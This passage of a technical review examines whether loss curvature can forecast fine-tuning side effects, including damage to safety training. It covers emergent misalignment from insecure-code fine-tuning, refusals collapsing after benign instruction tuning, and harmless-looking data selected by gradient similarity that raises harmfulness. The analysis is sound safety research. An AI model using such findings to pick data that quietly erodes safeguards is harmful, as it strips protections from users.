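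This comparison is between mixtures and doesn't track curvature over time, but it implies that a developer planning several rounds of training can't rely on one measurement made at the beginning. Measuring the terms again at every step avoids the errors of using an expansion far from the starting weights, but it requires carrying out the training. Curvature can also turn the training path toward sensitive directions, a mechanism researchers have studied in safety training.

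Curvature may barely change over a short run. Bolshim and Kugaevskikh (2026), in *Effect of class proportion shifts on classifier curvature*, trained a ResNet-18 to sort images into ten classes. They then froze everything except the output layer and made 60 more updates, with one class increased from 10% to 19% of the data. Before and after these updates, they measured the trace of the output layer's Hessian (the sum of its eigenvalues) on a fixed set of images from that class.

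They had forecast the change by adjusting the model's probabilities to the new class proportions. The forecast was a 15.4% decrease in the trace, and the actual decrease was 0.12%. The direction was right in all 20 cases, but predicting no change would have been more accurate in every one. They had assumed that the model would adapt fully to the new proportions. But it already gave the right answer an average probability of 0.997 on images of the chosen class, so the gradients were small and 60 updates hardly moved the weights.

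Bolshim and Kugaevskikh then built a second forecast. They averaged each class's gradient at the start, weighted these averages by the planned class proportions, and took one large step equivalent to 60 small ones. They tested this method unchanged on ten newly trained networks. It predicted an average decrease of 0.170%, and the actual decrease was 0.152%. Its average error was 0.022 percentage points, compared with 0.152 for a forecast of no change and 0.104 for a version that weighted all classes equally.

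The trace of the curvature changed by at most 0.26% in any test, so using the starting curvature throughout would have made almost no difference. That is encouraging for short runs on behaviors a model has already learned well, but the tests cover only the output layer, and the trace can stay nearly constant even if the curvature along a particular update changes.

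## Predicting the update from the fine-tuning data

The fifth premise of a curvature forecast is that a developer can predict the update Δ before training, from the starting weights, the fine-tuning data and the training settings.

Curvature alone can't replace this prediction. *Behavioral experiments for understanding catastrophic forgetting* (Bell and Lawrence, 2021) trained small networks on one fixed task and then on one of 30 second tasks. Each task was to sort images of stripes into two groups by stripe spacing. The second tasks all differed from the first by the same amount, but in random directions. Some changed mainly the spacing at which the groups divided, others mainly the angle of the stripes. Only 12 of the 30 raised the first task's loss by more than 0.2, and the loss afterwards ranged from 0.063 to 1.891. The networks had all learned the same first task, so its curvature should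 have been about the same each time, and the large differences in loss came from the updates.

Bell and Lawrence conclude that the first task's curvature only partly explains forgetting. This is evidence against forecasts that use the largest eigenvalue and ignore the second task, but not against ½ΔᵀHΔ, which changes with the update Δ even when H stays the same.

### One gradient step

The simplest estimate assumes that training keeps moving in the direction in which it starts. Let g_new be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights. With a learning rate of η, the first step of gradient descent changes the weights by −ηg_new. If we treat T steps as one large step, then Δ ≈ −ηTg_new, and the forecast for a reference loss with gradient g becomes

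−ηT gᵀg_new + ½(ηT)² g_newᵀHg_new.

Both terms now depend only on quantities that a developer can compute before training.

Bolshim and Kugaevskikh's second forecast used one large step of this kind, and it worked well for 60 small updates to an output layer. In longer runs, the gradient shrinks as the model learns, so the estimate overshoots. Suppose a weight starts at 0 and the new loss is ½(w − 1)². After 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1, the weight is almost 1, but the one-step estimate is 10, which would make the forecast damage 100 times too large.

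The first gradient can be informative even without extrapolating from it. Bell and Lawrence recorded its largest entry at the start of the second task, which takes a single backward pass. Over 30 random pairs of tasks, this number correlated with forgetting at 0.87 for stripes, 0.83 for handwritten digits and 0.67 for a ResNet-18 trained on photographs. It is a true forecast because it is measured before training on the second task. But it is one number for the whole run and contains no information about the old task, so a developer could use it to compare planned runs but not to predict which behavior a run would damage.

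The direction of the first step also depends on the optimizer. Developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant of it, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) builds on earlier work showing that Adam, early in training and with a small learning rate, moves every weight by about the same amount. The gradient then determines only whether each weight goes up or down, so a one-step estimate for Adam should use only the signs of the entries in g_new. With LoRA, the estimate must also account for the added matrices, since training changes only those.

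### The linearized model

A more careful estimate accounts for the model's errors shrinking during training but treats its outputs as linear in the weights. It predicts that a weight update Δ changes the output f(x) for input x by J_xΔ, where J_x is the matrix of first derivatives of f(x) with respect to the weights, evaluated at their starting values.

In this model, a training step on one input x′ changes the output for another input x by −ηK(x, x′) times the derivative of the loss with respect to the output for x′. The tangent kernel K(x, x′) = J_xJ_x′ᵀ is large when the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways. Because J_x, the derivative of the output for x with respect to the weights, stays fixed for every x, the kernel does too, and one can calculate the course of training from the starting model. With squared-error loss, there is an exact formula for the weights at every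 step.

Malladi and colleagues tested this account on RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in missing words. They used 14 classification tasks with 16 or 64 training examples per class, and phrased each task as filling in a blank. On 12 of the tasks, a classifier built from the starting model's kernel consistently performed at least 90% as well as real fine-tuning. On eight of those, the training also looked roughly linear.

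Malladi and colleagues used a generous standard for "roughly linear". The linearized model only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and they gave it the actual final update. They measured performance on the new task, not side effects. One exception was AG News, a task of sorting news articles by topic, where the kernel classifier did well but fine-tuning with Adam left the linear regime. They suggest that fine-tuning with a very small learning rate could have solved the task within that regime, while the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large to stay in it.

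Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, apply the same idea one step at a time to models that generate text. After a training step on the answer y′ to the prompt x′, the change in the log-probabilities for another prompt x is approximately

−η A(x) K(x, x′) G(x′, y′).

G is the model's error on the training answer, K is the tangent kernel, and A converts changes in scores into changes in log-probabilities. Averaging the formula over correct reference answers gives a change in the reference loss of −ηgᵀg_new, which is the gradient term of the one-step forecast. Curvature enters only in the terms the formula omits, which shrink with the square of the learning rate.

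Each token of an answer has its own kernel with every token of every training answer. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which uses the formula to study models that refuse harmless requests, therefore considers only the first token of an answer. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a score from a simplified model to identify harmful tokens before the weights change.

A forecast depends on how long a kernel measured at the start of fine-tuning remains useful. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) reports that Ren and Sutherland checked a weaker condition than a fixed kernel and found that the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable during fine-tuning. If this holds generally, a ranking of side effects made at the start could stay accurate through a long run even when the predicted sizes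 do not.

### Influence functions

Influence functions, which usually estimate the effect of removing a training example, can also estimate the effect of adding data. As Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, set out, the derivation starts from weights that minimize the original training loss. Suppose we add the new data to that loss with a small weight ε. At the new minimum the total gradient is zero. The original loss contributes a gradient of about HΔ there, and the new data contribute about εg_new. Setting the sum to zero gives

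Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g_new.

H is now the Hessian of the original training loss, and its inverse divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the curvature in that direction. The predicted update is therefore large in flat directions and small in steep ones. This makes sense if the model continues to train on its original data, because the original loss penalizes changes in steep directions. Ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new data, so this penalty is missing. The prediction is also the opposite of what Peng and colleagues measured, which was updates in steep directions, and Bae and colleagues' influence estimates matched the results of further training poorly.

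The choice of estimate can change which behavior appears at risk. In the earlier example with two weights, behavior A has curvatures of 100 and 1, and behavior B has 1 and 100. Suppose the original data consisted almost entirely of A, and the fine-tuning gradient is (1, 0.1). The table gives the quadratic forecast for three estimates of the update, each scaled to a length of 0.1.

| Estimate of the update | Weight that changes most | Forecast for A | Forecast for B |
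|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient step | first | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Early Adam step | both equally | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Influence function | second | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Influence functions also need the inverse of a huge matrix, so researchers approximate it. Hong and colleagues tested whether a more exact matrix gives better estimates. They trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits in 8 × 8 pixel images, then retrained them about 5,000 times per setting on random halves of the data to check how well the estimates from each matrix matched the ranking of the real effects of leaving data out. The full Hessian did best or roughly tied for best, followed by the Gauss-Newton matrix, the same matrix without curvature between layers, EK-FAC, and K-FAC.

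The size of an error in the matrix was a poor predictor of how much accuracy the influence estimates lost. The table shows how much each successive simplification contributed to the total matrix error and to the total loss of accuracy for an eight-layer network.

| Simplification | Share of matrix error, 10 epochs (%) | Share of lost accuracy, 10 epochs (%) | Share of matrix error, 1,000 epochs (%) | Share of lost accuracy, 1,000 epochs (%) |
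|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 3.5 | 71.6 | 0.04 | 5.2 |
| Dropping curvature between layers | 6.7 | 13.1 | 8.3 | 47.0 |
| Switching to EK-FAC | 29.6 | −2.3 | 50.7 | 8.7 |
| Switching to K-FAC | 60.2 | 17.6 | 41.0 | 39.2 |

After ten epochs (passes through the training data), when the network still made many errors, replacing the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix caused most of the loss of accuracy. This fits the earlier point that the two matrices differ most for half-learned skills. After 1,000 epochs, the curvature between layers mattered most.

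These results support computing better matrices, but only for ranking the effects of removing training data on tiny networks. Even an exact Hessian would not fix the mismatch between influence functions and ordinary fine-tuning, because the mismatch comes from the formula itself.

### Tangent-space overlap

The linearized model also gives a bound on side effects that doesn't require estimating the full update. *Local Edits, Global Spillover*, by Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues, studies models fine-tuned on a few examples with squared-error loss. It defines spillover as half the average squared change in the model's outputs on a chosen set of evaluation inputs. Like the KL divergence, spillover counts every change, including improvements.

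Their bound relies on three definitions.

- The fine-tuning tangent space contains every weight change that one can build by adding up multiples of the output gradients at the fine-tuning inputs. With m examples and k outputs per example, it has at most mk dimensions. In the linearized model, gradient descent never leaves this space.
- The population kernel K_eval is the average of J_xᵀJ_x over the evaluation inputs.
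- The tangent-space overlap γ measures how strongly the evaluation outputs respond to changes within the tangent space. Its square, γ², is the smallest value of vᵀK_evalv for any direction v of length 1 in that space.

Despite its name, the population kernel has an entry for each pair of weights, not for each pair of inputs. For half the squared error, H_out is the identity matrix, so the kernel is a Gauss-Newton matrix. K_eval depends only on the starting weights and the evaluation inputs, so a developer can compute it, or its product with any direction, before training. In the linearized model, the spillover is exactly ½ΔᵀK_evalΔ, which is the same as the quadratic forecast.

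Suppose a linear model outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and over the evaluation inputs x₁² averages 0.04, x₂² averages 1, and x₁x₂ averages 0. K_eval is then diagonal, with entries 0.04 and 1. If the output for the input (1, 0) is wrong by 1, gradient descent corrects it by changing w₁ by 1, and the spillover is ½ × 0.04 = 0.02. Correcting an error of 1 on the input (0, 1) changes w₂ by 1, and the spillover is ½ × 1 = 0.5. The two updates have the same length and correct errors of the same size, but the second causes 25 times as much spillover.

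For linear models in general, the spillover is at least

½γ²‖r‖²/σ²,

where r lists the model's initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, and σ is the most that a weight change of length 1 can alter its outputs on them. In the example both ‖r‖ and σ are 1, so the bound gives exactly 0.02 and 0.5.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a similar bound for nonlinear models, with an unspecified constant in place of ½. The bound holds when the initial errors are small enough, and the output gradients change slowly enough, to keep the weights close to their starting values during training.

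1. Correcting the errors requires some movement. The update must have a length of at least ‖r‖/(2σ).
2. Nearly all of the update lies in the tangent space. Each training step is a combination of the current output gradients, and these have barely changed since the start.
3. The overlap turns this movement into a change on the evaluation inputs. In the linearized model, an update of length d within the tangent space changes the outputs by at least γd, as a root mean square.
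4. The real model differs from the linearized one by an amount that grows with the square of the update's length. For a short enough update, this is too small to cancel the change.

In this proof, the closeness of the final weights makes spillover unavoidable, because it confines the update to directions that also affect other inputs. Theorists usually use the same closeness to show that training behaves well.

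### Tests against input distance

To test the theory, Awasthi and colleagues trained a linear model, a two-layer network, and a model with one attention layer on inputs from two artificial populations. They then changed the labels of a few inputs from the first population, fine-tuned the models on those inputs, and measured how much the outputs changed on inputs from the second. They averaged each result over 40 trials.

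In one experiment, the inputs of each population lay near a six-dimensional subspace of an 80-dimensional space. With 32 fine-tuning examples and no shared directions between the subspaces, the average squared change was 0.0026 for the linear model and 0.0062 for the attention model. When the two populations shared all six directions, the average squared change rose to 0.1555 and 0.1493, and the measured tangent-space overlap also rose. However, sharing directions also makes the inputs more alike, which could explain the result more simply.

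A second experiment tested one such explanation, that fine-tuning mostly affects nearby inputs. The two populations had the same center, but the second was more spread out, so its points lay farther from the fine-tuning data on average. Spillover increased with this distance. A linear model shows why, since doubling every evaluation input moves the inputs away from the fine-tuning data but also multiplies K_eval, and therefore the spillover, by four. The experiment rules out ordinary distance as a general predictor, but not every measure of similarity between inputs, because the tangent kernel in a linear model is itself such a measure, the dot product of two inputs.

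A penalty on distance from the starting weights made the attention model's updates much shorter, but the spillover was still large when the overlap was large.

These experiments differ greatly from training a language model. The models were tiny, and Awasthi and colleagues pretrained them for only 80 steps. They also fine-tuned them with 50 steps of Adam, whereas the theorem assumes that gradient descent runs until the errors disappear.

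The bound also weakens as the number of examples grows. If the linear model above has an error of 1 on both (1, 0) and (0, 1), the tangent space includes both directions, and γ² is the smaller curvature, 0.04. The bound is then ½ × 0.04 × 2 = 0.04, but the actual spillover is ½(0.04 + 1) = 0.52, so a low overlap does not guarantee low spillover. A language model outputs a score for every word in its vocabulary at each token of each training answer. With a vocabulary of 100,000, 400 answers of 100 tokens give four billion outputs, more than the number of weights in many small models. The tangent space could then include almost every direction, and the bound could be close to zero.

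A developer can avoid this weakness by using the linearized model to predict Δ, instead of relying on the worst direction. This is possible because the planned training data include the correct answers. The developer can then calculate ½ΔᵀK_evalΔ, which gives the correct value of 0.52 in the example with two errors.

The update is also harder to predict with the cross-entropy loss used for language models. Squared error reaches its minimum when every output is correct, but cross-entropy keeps falling as the right answer's score rises. A model that can fit its training data perfectly therefore never reaches a minimum, and the length of the update depends on when the developer stops training.

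### Learning rate and stopping time

The update depends on the training procedure as well as the data. In the linear example, stopping training when half the error remains makes the update half as large and the spillover a quarter as large. Bell and Lawrence saw a similar effect when they repeated their striped-image experiments with different learning rates. Among rates high enough for the networks to learn the tasks, higher rates caused forgetting in more task pairs.

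The stopping time can determine whether a serious side effect appears at all. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models on insecure code and looked for emergent misalignment. They compared each model with a copy trained on secure code to separate the effect of the insecure content from that of fine-tuning in general. Only two of the open-weight models became misaligned consistently, and both had more than 200 billion weights. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 without a significant drop in alignment, but its alignment fell sharply after that. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, a saved checkpoint had at least 90% of the new skill and no significant misalignment.

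A lower learning rate had a similar effect on GPT-4o. At 3% of the default rate, the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, and the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions shrank by 76.5%.

Even with the data and settings fixed, results varied with the random seed. Three other models became significantly misaligned with one seed but not with the other. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint came at step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A forecast of a single update can't capture this variation, so a developer would need to forecast a range of likely updates.

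Early stopping doesn't help when the task and the side effect are too closely related. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models to give reckless medical advice, all of them became misaligned, on average when they had learned only 39% of the task. No checkpoint had 90% of the skill and was still aligned.

Stopping fine-tuning early can also leave a model at its least safe. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four models with one to eight billion weights on harmless data for five epochs. Harmful answers generally became more common during the first two epochs and then less common. By the end, the two largest models were about as safe as at the start. Part of this pattern may come from how safety was measured, because some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered safety questions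 with a single letter, and the automated judge rated many of these meaningless answers as unsafe.

If the damage really rises and then falls, the quadratic forecast can't reproduce this for an update that only grows in one direction, because the predicted damage always increases along a straight line from a minimum of the reference loss. Either the loss must deviate from the quadratic approximation, or the update must change direction, which curvature can cause.

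The order in which training takes large and small steps also matters. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, prove that one step of gradient descent raises the loss on old data by at most

C₁η√ℓ + C₂η²ℓ,

where ℓ is the loss on the current batch of training examples, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The proof expands the old log-probabilities to second order and shows that the size of the new gradient is at most a constant times √ℓ. The constants cover the worst case over all old examples, so the bound is the same for every behavior and gives no ranking of side effects.

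The bound does suggest a different schedule, called FINCH, which makes the learning rate inversely proportional to √ℓ, up to a cap. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises fourfold. Training therefore takes small steps at first, when the model's errors are largest, and bigger ones later.

Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH by teaching two models facts about 200 fictional authors. The table shows accuracy on questions about these authors and the average change, in points, on four general benchmarks.

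| Training | Qwen3-4B: new facts (%) | Qwen3-4B: general change | Llama-3-8B: new facts (%) | Llama-3-8B: general change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Standard | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Small learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The small learning rate prevented most of the damage but also about half of the learning, unlike in the GPT-4o experiment. Writing insecure code may require little that GPT-4o doesn't already know, whereas no model could already know facts about invented people. With FINCH, the models learned the facts as well as with standard training and lost far less of their general abilities. Summed over three tasks and both models, scores on the general benchmarks fell by 3.9 points with FINCH and 61.9 with standard training, though gains on one benchmark can offset losses on another in these totals.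 The proof is for plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, so the theory doesn't fully explain the result.

The schedule also changed which ability declined most. With standard training, Llama lost 21.7 points on following exact instructions (IFEval), 10.4 on choosing sensible continuations (HellaSwag) and 3.6 on general knowledge (MMLU). With FINCH, it lost nothing on instructions, 4.2 points on continuations and 2.6 on knowledge. A forecast based only on the starting model and the data would have ranked the losses the same way for both runs, so at least one ranking would have been wrong.

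A forecast should therefore also account for the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the number of steps, which a developer knows in advance. The developer could do this by simulating the linearized model step by step with the planned settings. But each simulated step takes about as much computation as a real one, so the developer could train the model and test it with the same amount of computation.

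## Whether curvature can forecast damage to safety training

Fine-tuning on harmless data can badly weaken a model's refusals, which makes safety a demanding test for a curvature forecast. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer and colleagues argue that curvature determines how much harm a given update does, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss also steers training toward the most harmful updates. They derive a law for how fast the damage grows, but the proof has a gap, and their experiments test a simpler quantity that they compute after training.

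### Why unrelated fine-tuning should be harmless

Springer and colleagues start from a null model, a baseline in which fine-tuning moves the weights in a random direction. They assume that the safety-trained model answers exactly as intended, so the damage is the KL divergence between its old and new answers, or about ½ΔᵀFΔ. For a random update of length η in a model with n weights, the average damage is

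η²Tr(F)/2n,

where Tr(F)/n is the average curvature. Suppose a model has a billion weights, and F has a curvature of 1,000 in each of 100 directions and zero in all others. A random update of length 1 then does damage of about 0.00005. An update of the same length within the 100 steep directions would do damage of 500 by the same formula, ten million times as much.

Springer and colleagues cite experiments in which refusals dropped sharply within five steps of training on ordinary instructions. Under the null model, which treats fine-tuning on unrelated data as a random update, such training would almost never harm safety. Springer and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the null model's assumptions that updates have no structure and that F stays the same throughout training.

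### How curvature can steer training

The theory concerns models that meet three conditions. In the paper's notation, g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights θ*, ∇g is the Hessian of that loss, and P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the steep directions of F.

- **Low-rank sensitivity:** F has d steep directions with a curvature of at least λ each, and the curvatures in all other directions add up to at most ε.
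- **Initial orthogonality:** the fine-tuning gradient barely points into the steep directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
- **Curvature coupling:** as training proceeds, the gradient turns toward the steep directions, so ‖F^½P∇g·g‖ ≥ γ.

Springer and colleagues treat training as a continuous movement against the gradient, with t equal to the learning rate times the number of steps. At first the weights move by −tg. This movement changes the gradient by −t∇g·g, so the weights pick up an extra velocity of t∇g·g. Adding up the movement gives

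θ(t) − θ* = −tg + (t²/2)∇g·g,

plus terms of order t³. If the first term misses the steep directions and the second doesn't, the drift into them grows with t². Damage grows with the square of the drift, and therefore with t⁴.

A model with two weights illustrates the mechanism. Let w₁ start at 0 and w₂ at 1, and let the fine-tuning loss be −w₁w₂. Suppose the safety behavior depends on a single output equal to w₂, and the damage is half the squared change in that output. The first training step changes only w₁, which does not affect the output. But w₂ rises at a rate equal to w₁, so later steps change w₂ as well. After training time t, the damage is about t⁴/8, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about sixteen, from 0.0000125 at t = 0.1 to 0.0002 at t = 0.2.

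If the gradient already points into the steep directions at the start, the damage grows with t² and is larger early on. Springer and colleagues call this the more trivial case, but they don't measure which case applies to real fine-tuning. In Peng and colleagues' networks, updates concentrated in the steep directions of the old tasks. If the same is true for safety training, the gradient may often not start out orthogonal to those directions, in which case steering isn't needed to explain the damage.

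### Gaps in the proof

The proof combines two lower bounds. The drift into the steep directions, weighted by their curvature, is at least (γ/2)t² − εt, minus terms of order t³. The damage is at least half the square of this drift, minus a remainder proportional to ‖Δ‖³.

The drift bound is negative until t exceeds 2ε/γ, so it guarantees nothing before then. The appendix multiplies ε by the square root of the largest eigenvalue of F, which makes this threshold a hundred times larger if that eigenvalue is 10,000. The paper still states the fourth-power law for all times from zero up to some limit.

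The remainder is a more serious problem because it can be larger than the claimed damage. Early in training, the length of the update grows in proportion to t, so the remainder can be of order t³, which is larger than t⁴ when t is small. With γ = 1 and a remainder of exactly t³, the claimed damage at t = 0.1 is 0.0000125, but the remainder is 0.001. The proof in the appendix subtracts a term of order t³ and then drops it without explanation. Two other appendices, which relax the paper's assumptions, do not bound a term of the same order.

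Closing the gap requires further assumptions, as a small change to the example shows. Let the safety output be ½(w₂² − w₁²) instead of w₂. For small changes from the starting weights, this output still rises one-for-one with w₂ and doesn't respond to w₁, so F is the same and all three conditions hold with the same values. But during training, w₁² and w₂² grow at the same rate, so the output never changes and the damage is zero, although the law predicts damage of order t⁴.

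The output is preserved because the sensitive direction rotates as the weights move, and the effect of w₁ comes to cancel that of w₂. Springer and colleagues allow for rotation in an appendix, but their result there requires the coupling to outweigh the rotation, a requirement that isn't among the three conditions. A sound version of the law would have to account for the curvature of both the path and the outputs along it.

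The stated law also counts the steepness of F twice, because it makes the damage proportional to λγ²t⁴ and γ already contains F^½. Doubling F should double the damage, but the formula quadruples it. The proof in the appendix ends with γ²t⁴, without λ.

These errors undermine the claim that damage is inevitable under the three conditions, but not the more modest point that a fine-tuning gradient can start out harmless and become harmful. A developer could check for this before training by computing a single Hessian-vector product, ∇g·g, using it to predict Δ for a short run, and then estimating ½ΔᵀFΔ. The product takes little computation. Springer and colleagues call the necessary calculation computationally prohibitive, which is true of the full matrix ∇g, but the expansion doesn't need the full matrix.

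### The overlap score

Springer and colleagues instead tested how harmful models' answers were after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B on seven datasets, using both full fine-tuning and LoRA. An AI judge then rated the models' answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

| Fine-tuning data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
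| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| SamSum (summaries of dialogues) | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Random 100 (ordinary instructions) | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| GSM8K Random 100 (math) | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| Alpaca Top 100 (instructions selected as risky) | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
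| Pure Bad (harmful requests, answered) | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The paper concludes that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful and that the damage is unavoidable. The table doesn't support this for Llama with LoRA, where the dialogue and math data left the score essentially unchanged.

To test whether curvature explained the differences, Springer and colleagues computed a Fisher matrix for each weight matrix from gradients on 100 safe answers, using random projection to compress each gradient to 4,096 numbers. They compressed the total weight change from fine-tuning in the same way and calculated an "overlap score", ΔᵀFΔ. Apart from the compression and the missing factor of ½, this score is the quadratic forecast computed separately for each weight matrix, so it ignores curvature between layers.

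Under full fine-tuning, the two sets of bad advice had overlap scores similar to those of Pure Bad, and the benign datasets scored much lower. The score of Alpaca Top 100, the fourth dangerous dataset, did not clearly stand out from the benign ones. Springer and colleagues suggest that noise from the random projection or the variety of the Alpaca data may explain this. The miss is important because a developer could recognize the other three dangerous datasets by reading them, but Alpaca Top 100 consists of ordinary-looking instructions. Qwen's math data is also a problem because it counts as benign but raised harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the 3.68 from Alpaca Top 100.

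Alpaca Top 100 also shows that a method without curvature can sometimes forecast damage. Earlier researchers had chosen those 100 examples because their gradients on a different model, LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, resembled the gradients of harmful data. Under full fine-tuning, the selected examples made Llama much more harmful than 100 random ones did (3.70 against 1.76). Gradient similarity therefore predicted the damage before training, while the overlap score did not reflect it afterwards. With LoRA, however, the selected examples made Llama no more harmful than the random ones did.

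The overlap score had no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA. One explanation in the paper is that LoRA adds new dominant directions to the weights, which makes the original Fisher matrix less relevant. Another is that the score leaves out the steering effect. The second explanation is doubtful because the finished update already includes any drift that steering caused. However, the score misses changes in the Fisher matrix.

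The score can't be calculated until fine-tuning is finished, because the formula uses the fine-tuned weights, although Springer and colleagues present it as a way to assess risk in advance from the dataset and a stored Fisher matrix alone. By then, a developer can also ask the model the 520 harmful questions. The score also increases with the square of the update's length, and the researchers don't compare it with length alone, so some of the separation could just reflect how far each dataset moved the weights.

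Batra, Karuturi and colleagues also use ½ΔᵀFΔ in *The Geometry of Forgetting* and get a much closer fit. Across 30 tasks on LLaMA-3-8B, their predictions explained 99.1% of the variation in actual alignment degradation. Their formula, too, needs the update as an input, so the result supports the quadratic approximation but doesn't show that the damage can be forecast before fine-tuning.

Other researchers explain the damage without a Fisher matrix. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues) examines the similarity between the fine-tuning data and the safety-training data, which a developer could check before fine-tuning. For emergent misalignment, *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues) proposes that a model stores its features in overlapping form, so strengthening one also strengthens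 similar harmful ones, and derives this effect from the gradient.

### How safety curvature changes during fine-tuning

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the Fisher matrix for refusals before and after fine-tuning to see how much it changed. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training on either 256 or about 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned each version on 100 ordinary Alpaca instructions. The attack success rates below are for harmful requests, and the MMLU scores are for full fine-tuning.

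| Starting model | Attack success before (%) | After full fine-tuning (%) | After LoRA (%) | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 68.6 | 55.0 |
| 256 safety examples | 0 | 85.7 | 24.5 | 66.5 | 52.5 |
| 10,000 safety examples | 0 | 59.6 | 11.0 | 63.1 | 47.2 |

Guo and colleagues emphasize that safety collapsed while general ability declined only mildly. That fits Qwen2.5-7B, which lost three to five points on MMLU, but not Llama, which lost 14 to 16.

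Their measurements partly support the low-rank condition. Within the 64 steepest directions of each weight matrix, the steepest accounted for 49% of the curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. However, refusals tend to share wording, so their gradients may be alike for reasons that have little to do with safety. Both curvature matrices come from 100 examples, so neither can have more than 100 directions with nonzero curvature. The same limit applies to the low-rank pattern that Springer and colleagues report.

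Extra safety training reduced the largest eigenvalues for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. After fine-tuning on 100 ordinary instructions, the largest eigenvalue for refusals in one part of the final layer rose 11.2-fold, while the one for science questions rose 1.2-fold. Guo and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning preserves the model's knowledge of harmfulness but disrupts the late step that turns it into a refusal.

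The choice of matrix may explain much of this pattern. Guo and colleagues use the empirical Fisher, with refusals as the correct answers. Safety training makes the model more certain of its refusals, which should shrink the gradients and therefore the matrix. Once fine-tuning has broken the refusals, both should grow again. So the increase in curvature could be a result of the damage rather than its cause, although this alone wouldn't explain why the middle layers kept getting flatter.

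The flattening makes a forecast based on curvature misleading. For the same update, a curvature a hundred times smaller implies about a hundredth of the damage, but attack success after fine-tuning was 59.6% for the version with 10,000 safety examples, not very far below the original model's 75.4%.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether conflicting gradients caused the damage. They fine-tuned on the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data. Attack success was 53% to 55%, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples. A second selection method reduced attack success less, and for the version with 10,000 safety examples the selected data did more harm than random data. A forecast based on the starting gradients would therefore have some value but would miss most of the danger. This fits the claim that a safe initial direction doesn't guarantee safety, though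 similarity to harmful data isn't the same as overlap with the steep directions of F.

### Whether safety has directions of its own

If refusals depended on a few directions in weight space that nothing else used, developers could block weight changes along those directions and train freely along all the others. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah et al., 2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models. It applied singular value decomposition to the difference between each model's weights before and after alignment or safety training to find the main directions of change.

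They then fine-tuned the models on math or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay along the main directions. Math and harmful updates had the same share of their squared length along these directions. But math updates along these directions improved math more, and harmful updates along them caused more harm, than updates of the same size along random directions.

In a more practical test, they fine-tuned on a mixture of 80% math and 20% harmful data and removed the part of the update along the main directions. This reduced both harmfulness and math accuracy. Removing random directions instead reduced harmfulness at about the same rate and lowered accuracy less. They also compared the main directions of different updates. In the aligned models, the updates for math and for harmful answers overlapped most. If safety had its own directions, one would expect the updates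 from alignment and harmful training to overlap most, because they change safety in opposite ways.

These results don't contradict the low-rank condition, because F can be steep in only a few directions even if math ability depends on those same directions. The main directions of a weight change are those in which training moved the weights most. They needn't be the steepest directions of F, where moving the weights most affects the loss, so the experiments are only indirect evidence about Fisher matrices. An earlier version of the paper, *Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct*, made the broader claim in its title, and the later title limits the claim to linear separation.

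Shared directions are a bigger problem for constraining fine-tuning than for forecasting its damage. Blocking updates along them also blocks useful learning, but ½ΔᵀFΔ can correctly predict the damage to refusals even if the update also damages math. Predicting which of the two will be damaged more is harder, because their curvature matrices have to differ along the planned update. Guo and colleagues compared how concentrated the curvature was for refusals and for science questions, but not whether it lay in the same directions.

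### A loss landscape that keeps its shape

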